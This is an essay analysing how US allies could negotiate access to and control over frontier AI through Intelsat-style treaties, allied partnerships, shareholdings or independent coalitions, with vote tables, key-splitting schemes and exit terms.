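The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the US share. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed at least one European vote. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

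Intelsat's founders signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that started the process, and the first satellite flew in 1965. They moved quickly partly because they left the hardest questions for later. The final agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent. The Europeans accepted poor terms at first because everyone expected the American lead to shrink.

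Allies should be wary of making the same bargain over AI. Forethought's draft treaty is also an interim arrangement, which members would replace within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI made the United States much stronger, the other members would renegotiate from a weaker position than they hold today. They would do better to write the later terms into the first agreement, such as a cut in the American share of the vote to 40 percent on a fixed date.

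The analogy with satellites fails in other ways too. Intelsat could give its members technical data because militaries kept their classified satellites separate, and American arms export rules still limited what Intelsat could learn from military systems. A frontier model can be useful to both a bank and an air force, and anyone with its weights can copy it. Governments controlled much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and would have to agree to the project or be forced into it.

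Allies have more to bargain with now than they had in 1964. The Europeans considered building a rival satellite system but realised they couldn't. They had no rocket able to lift communications satellites into high orbit until 1979, and the *Johnson Directive* (1965), which committed the United States to a single global system, let Washington decline to supply space technology. In AI, by contrast, the United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories.

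### How the votes fall in Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's proposal, the nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight would share 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, which Forethought calls states in good standing, would receive 10 percent. The organisation would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other members, including companies. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, except that companies would have no votes.

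Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing weights and amending the treaty. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States can block any decision because the other countries can never hold more than 48 percent of the votes between them.

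Whether it could also carry major decisions alone depends on how the treaty counts votes. The proposal leaves this unclear, including whether only voting shares count towards the total.

| Who holds votes | American share of votes | Two thirds without help? |
|---|---|---|
| The nine founders only | 52 of 67, or 78% | Yes |
| Founders and states in good standing | 52 of 77, or 68% | Yes |
| Founders and governments that buy the whole 23% | 52 of 90, or 58% | No |
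| All of these | 52 of 100, or 52% | No |

The first two rows apply before the organisation sells any shares, or if companies buy them all. If the treaty instead required two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, the founders would together hold 67 percent and need 66.7 percent to pass a major decision. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares of about 1.9 percent each, any one of them could then block a major decision until other governments bought shares. The wording of this requirement could therefore determine whether the United States has control or a small founder such as New Zealand has a veto.

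Requiring six founders to agree protects partners much better than requiring two thirds of the votes. The United States would need five others to agree, and any four founders could block it. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which Forethought chose for their role in the chip supply chain, could do so together. But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that draft, the United States could begin with enough votes to amend the treaty alone. A partner should insist on restoring the founders' rule.

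It should also check which decisions count as major. The draft bars members from using more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model unless the organisation approves. The list of major decisions does not include approving these runs, so Washington could allow an American company's run and refuse a German one. The list also omits raising or lowering the threshold and withdrawing a member's hosted access. After June 2026, partners would most fear losing that access.

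Members also get less access than Intelsat's members did. The draft promises them profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips, but not weights, training methods or technical data. Their access to hosted models seems little better than that of a state in good standing that has paid nothing. If current trends continue, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a small founder with an equal share of the 15 percent would owe almost $19 billion of that. In the joining formula, much of v would have to come from profits and votes, so a partner that mainly wants to use the model should ask for a higher rung of access, such as weights in sealed hardware on its own soil.

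### Splitting the weights among founders

To stop the United States from seizing the model, Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

The founders would probably split the key rather than the weights, because the weights are a very large file. A standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key as a point on a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and six determine a suitably chosen curve. Each founder would hold a different point, so any six could reconstruct the curve and find the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

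Under this rule, decryption could go ahead without the United States. The other eight founders could supply the six points needed, with two to spare, and they could probably run the model too, since half the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The key would still work even if they deployed the model in breach of the treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote that they couldn't reach without the United States.

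American negotiators would surely notice this. They could demand a second lock that only Washington can open, but then the United States could deny the model to everyone else, and partners would again depend on its goodwill. A compromise would be to give the United States three points and the eight partners one each, and to require eight of the 11 points to decrypt the model. The United States would then need five partners, as it does for major decisions. The partners could decrypt the model without the United States only if all eight agreed. This would give them some protection if the United States broke the agreement, and would prevent a few unhappy members from taking the model for themselves.

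Splitting the encryption key protects the weights only while they are stored. A computer needs them in a usable form to run the model, and training changes them constantly. If American staff ran the data centre where the organisation trained its newest model, they could copy the weights before anyone encrypted them. The founders would therefore need sealed hardware and inspectors from several countries on site during training.

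The design makes the stored key much harder to steal, because a thief would need points from six governments instead of one. But Forethought also spreads the data centres across the founding countries, which gives thieves more places to steal the model from. If the organisation ran the model in all nine countries, and each site had the 2 percent yearly chance of theft used in the earlier example, the chance of at least one theft would be about 17 percent a year. Running the newest model at two or three well-guarded sites would reduce this risk, but founders without a site would be less sure they could keep using it.

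### Sharing the shutdown switches

Under Forethought's proposal, the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, in case the United States takes full control of them after creating AGI.

The proposal does not specify how many leaders would have to act together to shut the project down. If one were enough, a single leader's misjudgment could stop it. If each of the nine leaders independently had a 3 percent chance each year of deciding to shut it down without good reason, the chance of at least one unjustified shutdown would be 24 percent a year. Requiring two leaders to act would cut that to about 3 percent. The drawback is that a partner that spotted an American seizure would have to persuade another government quickly, so a threshold of two is probably better than five.

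A shutdown switch also has to work when somebody is trying to block it. If it works by sending a command, whoever controls the building can cut the cable that carries it. Belfield describes a mechanism for controlling smuggled chips that would work better here. A small processor on each chip requires a signed certificate at regular intervals, and the chip slows down or stops if none arrives, so cutting the cable would slow or stop the chips. Several parties could each hold part of the power to sign. Belfield warns that developing such features without making chips slower or less secure takes time, so a project that started soon might have to begin without them.

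Forethought concedes that the United States might reject shared switches and mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would be easier to accept, but it would do little to stop a seizure. If the partners owned half the chips and destroyed them, the United States would still have the other half.

### Whether Washington would sign and partners would believe it

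Forethought argues that the United States would largely control a near-monopoly on AGI while others shared the cost. It would also secure its chip supply and attract foreign researchers who might not want to help one country become dominant. The country would give up sole control of major decisions, but the plan's other terms are not very onerous. Keeping half the data centres in the United States should help win over Congress.

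The threats that would push Washington to agree are much less convincing. They include withholding chipmaking machines, selling them to China instead and even attacking data centres. Forethought admits that many of the demands are very unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and could leave them powerless. This may be true, but the same belief that made the threats more credible would also make sole control more valuable to the United States, and so make Washington more determined to resist them.

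AI companies may be another obstacle. The LessWrong forum post *open global investment comparisons and critique* rates companies' likely openness to an Intelsat model as low, compared with medium or medium-high for Bostrom's model. The ratings are only weak evidence because they come partly from Bostrom's own opinions and partly from the post's author.

Co-development could also be slow. The first Intelsat agreement took two years to negotiate, and its replacement took another four. Spreading the computing across borders could slow development as well. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. Larger models and better networks might change this figure, but American companies would tell Washington that the project was throwing away its lead.

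Partners would have reason to believe the promise if the safeguards worked before they gave up their alternatives, but the draft does not guarantee this. Members agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, which weakens their alternatives immediately, while the split keys and switches may take years to perfect. The draft also has no withdrawal clause. A partner could ask for the training ban to take effect only after inspectors had tested the safeguards, and for the right to resume its own training if the United States broke the agreement.

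Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to encourage China to join, though Taiwan could buy shares later. The project would depend on Taiwanese factories without giving Taiwan a founder's key or switch, and Taiwan might reasonably ask for both.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's partnership would start smaller and let the United States make the decisions. Allies and companies could negotiate terms beforehand, raise objections and leave, but they probably wouldn't have votes. If they did, he expects the United States would worry about being outvoted or stuck.

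| Phase | What happens | What a dissatisfied partner can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Governments settle funding and location, and order the next generation of chips | Decline to join |
| 2. Pilot | The partnership builds a cluster and trains one frontier model | Leave after one model |
| 3. Growth | It trains a larger model every year or two if the last one went well | Refuse the next payment |
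| 4. Consolidation | Remaining private and national projects join, and the best chips go first, or only, to the partnership | Leave, but with older chips and few other suppliers |
| 5. Agreements with rivals | The project becomes a site for monitoring and inspection | Much the same as in phase 4 |

The stages are the best part of the design for partners. Belfield forecasts that the cost of a training cluster will grow roughly tenfold with each generation. If the first three clusters cost 1, 10 and 100, a partner that left before the third would avoid about 90 percent of their total cost. It would also have seen how Washington behaved over two models, which is much better evidence for estimating p than a promise.

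This protection mostly disappears in phase 4. Belfield would still allow private training but would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first. In the joining formula, this attracts partners more by lowering o, the value of staying outside, than by raising v. A government that joined for this reason might pay its share and contribute little else. Partners should therefore settle their long-term access before agreeing to consolidation, because they will have less bargaining power afterwards.

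#### Access to the pilot's model

Users in member countries could reach the model through a central hosted service. Alternatively, the partnership could transfer the model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it locally. Belfield compares this transfer to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a power station uses it up, but a licensed company could copy the weights and still show an inspector the original file. The partnership would need sealed hardware to have similar control over the weights.

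The clusters would be in the United States, under American guard. This makes theft less likely than spreading them across nine national sites would, and avoids the delays of training across borders. It also means that partners would pay for buildings they could never possess. If Washington seized the clusters, they would already be on its territory and under its control. As a remedy, a partner could ask for either a licence to keep a copy of the model weights at home or a refund of its contributions if the United States withdrew access.

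The project might struggle to keep up with private companies. Belfield assumes it would be too late to get the chips already on order and would wait for the next generation. Since leading models can become outdated within months, the pilot's model might be behind the best commercial one by the time partners received it. Partners would be wise to keep their commercial contracts during the pilot, and to judge the pilot more by how well the governments worked together than by the model.

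#### What the F-35 and the atomic bomb show

Belfield describes the F-35's partnership levels as reflecting how much each partner paid and how much technology it received. This description makes paying more look like a better deal than it was, since even Britain never got the source code.

Belfield also gives the F-35's initial research and development cost as $400 billion, similar to the cost of a future AI cluster. Di Domenico's figure for the development phase was $30 billion, so Belfield's number is probably closer to the cost of buying the whole American fleet. The partners paid about 15 percent of development, or $4.5 billion. The same share of $400 billion would be $60 billion, more than 13 times as much. The F-35 is therefore not evidence that allies would pay $60 billion for consultation alone.

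Belfield writes that the United States gave its allies no access to the atomic bomb and no role in decisions about it. He qualifies this slightly in a footnote, saying that Britain and Canada took a limited part, mainly by handing over research and some scientists, but had no say in decisions and could not get the bomb after the war. He is right about the loss of access after the war but wrong about wartime decisions, since the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use.

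Britain had stronger formal rights in the Manhattan Project than partners would have under Belfield's proposal, and it still lost its access within a year of the war's end. This weakens his case for relying on consultation. He treats the project as a closed national effort that his partnership would improve on, but Britain was a partner in it.

#### Allied leverage

Washington would probably accept Belfield's terms more readily than Forethought's, since it would keep control of both the decisions and the computing clusters. Allies would share the cost and supply chips, talent and energy. Belfield also thinks a joint project would worry China less than a secret American one, because Washington would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with so many partners watching.

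If the United States refused to include its allies, they could threaten to put those resources into a project of their own. Belfield treats this as a distant second choice and doubts that the threat is fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. The allies could probably use the threat to get into the US-led project, but not to win a veto once inside. A Dutch or Japanese minister could more believably threaten to slow one shipment of equipment than to leave the American alliance.

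### Buying shares instead of joining

Under Open Global Investment, which Bostrom calls "basically the status quo", companies would develop AGI, investors around the world would own them, and the host government would regulate them. Bostrom offers the model for comparison, without great confidence that it is best. There could be one dominant company or several. Allied governments could invest through sovereign wealth funds or leave investing to their citizens and pension schemes.

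This is the fastest of the three designs because the United States would have little to set up. The government would have to promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom expects these promises to hold better than a new treaty would, because property law is long established and powerful Americans would also own shares. A president who seized a company would be taking money from American voters and donors as well as from foreign investors such as a Norwegian fund.

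A share, however, gives its owner a claim on profits but no right to use the model. If an allied fund had owned a tenth of Anthropic in June 2026, the Commerce Department's order would still have cut off its country's cyber agency. A promise against expropriation would not have helped, because Washington would not have taken the fund's shares. The shares would also have been poor insurance against losing access, because a ban on foreign users lowers the company's revenue and the shares would probably lose value just when the country was cut off.

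Shareholder votes may give allies less influence than their investment suggests. Bostrom gives the example of three share classes with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued only the first and third classes, with 99 shares of the first for every one of the third, holders of the third class would own 1 percent of the shares and cast 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom wants voting rights spread widely, but a founder or a government might keep the class with the most votes. An ally should check how many votes its shares carry before treating them as a form of control.

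He also suggests putting some of the company's data centres in other countries, so that a host government would find it harder to take everything. If Washington broke its promises, an ally could seize the machines on its own territory. The ally would gain chips, but the company could still withhold the weights by encrypting them or deleting them remotely. As in Forethought's plan, more sites would also give thieves more targets.

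Partners would probably believe a promise about dividends more easily than one about access. Investors already hold shares in American companies on these terms, and the United States has strong reasons to protect its reputation with them. But a government that wants to run a model during a crisis also needs a contract for access. It could, for example, buy shares under a deal that requires the company to keep a recent model in sealed hardware in the buyer's country. The United States would have to give export approval for the arrangement in advance, or it could block it when the ally most needed it.

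### When partners should bargain

Forethought's and Belfield's proposals both rely on allies using their position in the chip supply chain to get better terms. Forethought notes that the United States could escape this dependence by building a domestic chip industry or acquiring enough chips to develop AGI. Allies therefore have the most leverage before a large purchase. If developers still need new chips for each generation of models, some of that leverage will return every year or two, so allies can link each delivery to a specific step, such as installing model weights on their soil. This may not last, because a sufficiently capable AI might help the United States replace foreign suppliers.

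Forethought also recommends that the other democracies agree on their terms before approaching Washington. The Europeans did this in 1963 and negotiated over satellites as a bloc. The United States responded by insisting that Canada, Japan and Australia take part as a counterweight. It could use Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand the same way today, since they rely on it for intelligence. With their support, it would have five of the nine founders and need only one more. The four chip-making founders would therefore gain most by agreeing in advance that none of them would be the sixth until Washington accepted their terms on access.

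## Setting terms when the United States is not a member

Allies that can't get acceptable terms from the United States could build a frontier model without it. Two plans describe how, one at an expected cost of tens of billions of dollars and the other at $500 billion. Allies could instead leave model-building to American developers and offer them sites, data or supplies in return for access.

### The Blueprint's partnership

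*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. It does not name the founding countries, so no government can yet estimate what it would pay or what share of the votes it would have.

The members would start with far less computing power than the United States. By the count the paper uses, the other G7 countries had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, and the United States had about 14 times as much. The EU plans to have five computing centres, called gigafactories, with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. American companies sell most such chips, so the US government could still slow the partnership by blocking their export.

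The paper's assessment of talent is more hopeful, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who now work in the United States, such as someone who grew up in France and works at an American laboratory. The partnership would have to persuade them to return home.

The founders would decide who may use the models. They could license them to all members equally, or scale each member's rights to what it contributes in money, chips, data or staff. They could also run the models centrally or publish them for anyone to download. Publishing would give a country that paid nothing the same model as one that paid billions, so few governments would join unless members could use the model for about a year before its release. A central service would make members depend on the country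 that hosts it. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it harder to decide to withhold a model than a single state would. Access would therefore be more likely to last, but only if the host can't switch off the service without the others' consent.

The agreement would protect what members already own and have them share what they develop together, including trade secrets. Trade secrets matter more than patents because frontier developers mostly keep their methods secret. If the French developer Mistral joined, its existing training methods would be protected as background information. The other members might then pay for a model they couldn't rebuild. Airbus had a similar fear about the FCAS fighter.

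Members could keep control of their data more easily. The paper points to Franco-British work on federated learning, in which each computing centre trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The paper leaves open who would own a model that one member adapts at home, and it sets no terms for a member that wants to leave.

### Leicht's $500 billion coalition

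In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that a project that falls short of the frontier would not be worth its cost as a route to independence. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wrote the essay days after the June 2026 restrictions. He says readers may take it as a plan or as proof that no government would ever pay for one.

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
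|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing developers | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power and public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Leicht admits that his computing figures might be far off. The two plans' figures differ partly because they count different things. The Blueprint projects that, excluding salaries, one leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and one cluster will cost $20.6 billion. Even so, Leicht's budget for chips and data centres would pay for about 14 such clusters. He wants 3 million chips, about six times as many as the EU's gigafactories are due to hold.

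The most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would leave a place open for Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join while they depend on American security guarantees. If the first three paid in proportion to the size of their economies, the EU would pay more than four-fifths of the bill. For Canada and Australia, the EU could then become the new lead state.

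A single new company would build the model. It would absorb teams from Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha, largely regardless of how those firms are organised now. This avoids the problem in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) of two companies that each want to lead. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the company but not to take part in technical decisions. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access one tier below the members', without full voting rights.

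Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. If Washington restricts the best models, a follower can't study them or train on their answers. If Washington doesn't, he thinks allies would do better to import the models. But he concedes that followers weaken American developers' bargaining power a little and let a country adapt a model to sensitive data in private. This gives a follower some value as an outside option even if most users prefer the American model. Britain's own nuclear weapons helped it in a similar way in 1958.

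### How Washington could buy off members

Leicht worries that the United States would approach members one at a time. It might offer a close ally such as Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and he doubts Britain would refuse. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues more generally that Washington has more leverage in bilateral talks than against a cohesive bloc. The EU offers only partial protection, because Washington can also approach its 27 governments separately.

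The Netherlands would be the most damaging member to lose. The coalition would need American chips, and if the United States banned their export, Leicht proposes that the coalition withhold supplies that chipmakers need, above all Dutch lithography machines. He hopes that Nvidia, which depends on those supplies, would then lobby for the coalition. If the Netherlands accepted a separate deal, the coalition would lose its main protection against a chip ban.

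To discourage such deals, Leicht suggests that members pledge most of their money, talent and infrastructure in a form they can't take back. A member that left early would also lose its equity in the company. Suppose a member owes $50 billion and has paid $30 billion into a joint account. If it could withdraw the unspent part, Washington could persuade it to leave with a smaller offer. A refund protects a partner from a lead state that breaks its promises, but in a coalition of near-equals it can make leaving too easy.

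The irrevocable pledge works better for money than for anything else. If Australia left, it could cut the power to a data centre on its territory despite the agreement, and engineers can resign. The coalition should therefore take most of the pledge in cash and avoid training a model at a single site that one member could close.

### Leaving with a copy of the weights

A ban on leaving makes members more likely to stay, but it may stop countries from joining. A right to leave with a copy of the model's weights has the opposite effects.

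Suppose joining costs a government 10. The project is equally likely to go well, which is worth 22 to the government, or badly, which is worth 1, perhaps because the other members give it a worse model than they promised. An American access deal is worth 4, and the government could still get one if it left later. A copy of the weights is worth 6 to a member that leaves.

| Exit term | Expected value of joining | Joins? | American offer needed to draw it out of a successful project |
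|---|---|---|---|
| No right to leave | 1.5 | No | No offer works |
| May leave with nothing | 3 | No | More than 22 |
| May leave with a copy | 6 | Yes | More than 16 |
| Gets a copy only if the others break the agreement | 6 | Yes | More than 22 |

If the government has no right to leave, it expects half of 22 plus half of 1, minus its payment of 10. That is 1.5, well below the 4 it could get from the American deal. If it has a copy, it can leave a failing arrangement with 6 and still take the American deal, so the bad outcome is worth 10 instead of 1. But the copy also means Washington can persuade the government to leave with a smaller offer when the project is going well.

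A copy is probably worth more if the project succeeds, which makes this problem worse. If its value rose to 15, an American offer of just over 7 would be enough. Courts are unlikely to keep a government in a coalition against its will, so in practice an outright ban on leaving would usually mean that a member who leaves takes nothing with it.

The last row of the table combines the advantages. A member that leaves because the others cheated it gets a copy of the weights, while one that leaves for a better offer from Washington gets nothing. These terms require a referee who can decide whether the others broke the agreement. The members should also install the copy in advance, in sealed hardware on each member's soil, with the referee holding the key, because a coalition that has already broken one promise might not deliver the weights when asked. A member that leaves should remain bound by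 the rules on third-party transfer, or it could give its copy to Washington as part of a new deal.

This arrangement is less helpful to a government whose voters turn against AI, which would leave with nothing even if it had acted in good faith. Members could let such a government keep hosted access for a year while it finds a substitute. That access would be worth much less than the weights, so offering it would do little to help Washington buy members off.

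### Trading data centres for access

Leicht would rather avoid a coalition if allies can get dependable access to American models. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he favoured deals in which a country helps an American developer build a data centre quickly, and the developer promises in return to offer its models in that country whenever it offers them in the United States. Developers are short of computing power to serve their users, so he thinks a country that can get a gigawatt of data-centre capacity running within one to two years has a good basis for such a deal. Forethought also advises middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies.

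Leicht prefers to deal with the companies because talks with Washington tend to spread to other subjects. Britain and the United States had a technology deal that included data centres, and in December 2025 the American side brought food standards into the negotiations. OpenAI later backed out of part of its investment, citing energy prices and copyright, so the example also counts against trusting the companies.

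He expects developers with data centres abroad to lobby for exemptions for the countries that host them. Access for governments, or access to restricted models like Mythos, would also require firms in those countries to pass American security checks, including checks on their ties to China. Tom Reed, the interviewer, cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration linked to China.

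A promise of equal access might not have helped much in June. Leicht says the shutdown of Fable did not breach equal access, because Americans lost the model too. But the order targeted only foreigners, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A developer that obeyed such an order could probably claim it had no choice. A host country should therefore reserve the right to take over the data centre's capacity for its own use if equal access ends for any reason, including an American order. It could then run an open model there, though it would still be worse off than before.

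### Industrial data as flowback

European manufacturers can also offer data about how they make things. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) attacks a later essay by Leicht, *Alliance Engine*. Caffarra is a competition economist who wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure. By her account, Leicht proposes that American developers supply the models and European manufacturers supply the data and expertise, while governments subsidise joint ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Leicht expects that neither side could take all the gains, because each would need the other.

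Data that a partner provides in exchange for access is a form of flowback if the developer may train on it, because training improves the developer's model. Suppose a German bearing maker lets a model learn from ten years of machine settings and scrap records. The model learns which settings produce fewer faulty bearings, and the developer can sell that knowledge to a competitor in Ohio. The German company has handed over an improvement even if its contract never mentions one, so it has less reason to collect good data.

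Data also loses its bargaining value faster than other contributions. A developer needs power for its data centre every day and new chips for each generation of models, but the bearing maker can't take its records back once the developer has trained on them. A manufacturer with a ten-year access deal should therefore deliver its data in instalments and stop if the developer worsens the terms.

Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, questions the claim by supporters of such deals that the model would run locally and the data would never go to California. She argues that a useful model inside a company would have to take in its trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and margins, on an American cloud company's computers. Sealed hardware and regular inspections could reduce the risk of this data leaking, but a ban on training models with it is hard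 to check unless the inspectors can see what data leaves the building.

Her stronger objection applies even if the data never leave. Once a factory has built its processes around one model, it has no good alternative, and the developer can demand more of the profit. If switching models would cost the bearing maker €2 million before integration and €20 million afterwards, the developer could raise its price after integration by almost €20 million before switching became worthwhile. Caffarra compares this to the 2 million mobile apps that depend on two app stores. She also doubts that any contract can hold for long as circumstances change.

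This is the hold-up problem, and Leicht's argument about mutual need doesn't fully answer it. The developer may need European industry as a whole, but it can manage without any one bearing maker. Manufacturers would have a stronger position if they negotiated together and kept their records in a form any model could use. They could also test an open-weight model on the same tasks each year. Caffarra says such models, particularly Chinese ones, have come much closer to the American frontier and that European companies are adopting them. A Chinese model may raise security concerns, but Beijing can't withdraw a copy already running on a company's own machines.

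Supply-chain positions are probably better to trade than data. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht's coalition plan, suggests that middle powers first pool these positions and use them to bargain for access, before deciding whether to build. This would cost much less than $500 billion. It could also make a later project harder to protect, because Leicht's plan relies on one of those positions, the supply of Dutch chipmaking machines, to deter a chip ban. Any allied promise to keep supplying the machines in return for model access should therefore lapse if the United States stops supplying either models or chips.

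### What governments have committed

The Blueprint put EU commitments to AI computing at more than €20 billion in November 2025. This covers the gigafactories and smaller centres, including Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips that was already running. The total is less than a tenth of Leicht's budget for chips and data centres, and it pays for general-purpose infrastructure, not a joint model. Governments and researchers expect to use those machines, so a coalition would first have to persuade them to give up some of their time.

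Other efforts were mainly national or commercial. Fortune (2026) reported in April that South Korea was backing a large state-led programme and that the Emirati company G42 was investing heavily in computing power. It also presented the deal between Cohere and Aleph Alpha as a sign that middle powers were trying to offer an alternative to the United States and China. The deal joins companies from two likely members of Leicht's coalition, but it does not commit their governments to share a model.

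Political support for joint action was uneven. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together. Nine months later, Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* described the response as "distinctly patchy", though its subject was foreign policy in general. In August, Germany's economy minister said that her country probably wouldn't win the race in large language models but was well placed in industrial AI. A government with that view would be more likely to use its factories as leverage than to pay the largest share of a frontier project.

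### When to build, bargain or wait

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and his co-authors at Carnegie set out four scenarios that depend on how fast the best AI models improve and how far ahead they are of open or cheap ones. In one of them, Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Best choice under the joining formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Bargain first, and build only with full funding |
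| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Build, and bargain for access in the meantime |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt cheap models quickly, and wait to build |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Wait to build |

A small gap makes the outside option more valuable, because a country can download a model nearly as good as the one it would pay for. Building then makes little sense, however fast models improve. When the gap is large, speed matters more, because a coalition that needs two years to reach the frontier is more likely to catch up if the frontier moves slowly. In Chokepoint World, it might spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still be behind. Leicht would reply that this is the world in which a country most needs its own model, and he may be right, but a half-funded project would not meet that need.

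Governments don't know which scenario they are in, and they may move from one to another. Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect supply-chain leverage to be useful in almost every scenario, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open and gather information. A ministry could start by giving the best open model and the best American one the same few hundred tasks every three months. The results would help settle much of the disagreement between Caffarra, who thinks the gap is narrowing, and Leicht, who fears that Washington will widen it by restricting the best models.

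Reed reports Leicht's estimate that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost of the $500 billion project. A coalition that waits six months might learn that cheap models are good enough and save the whole $500 billion, or it might still have to build, for $600 billion. On cost alone, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of learning that it needn't build is more than one in six, about 17 percent. That threshold would be higher if getting the model six months late did serious harm, and could be lower if the project might well fail anyway.
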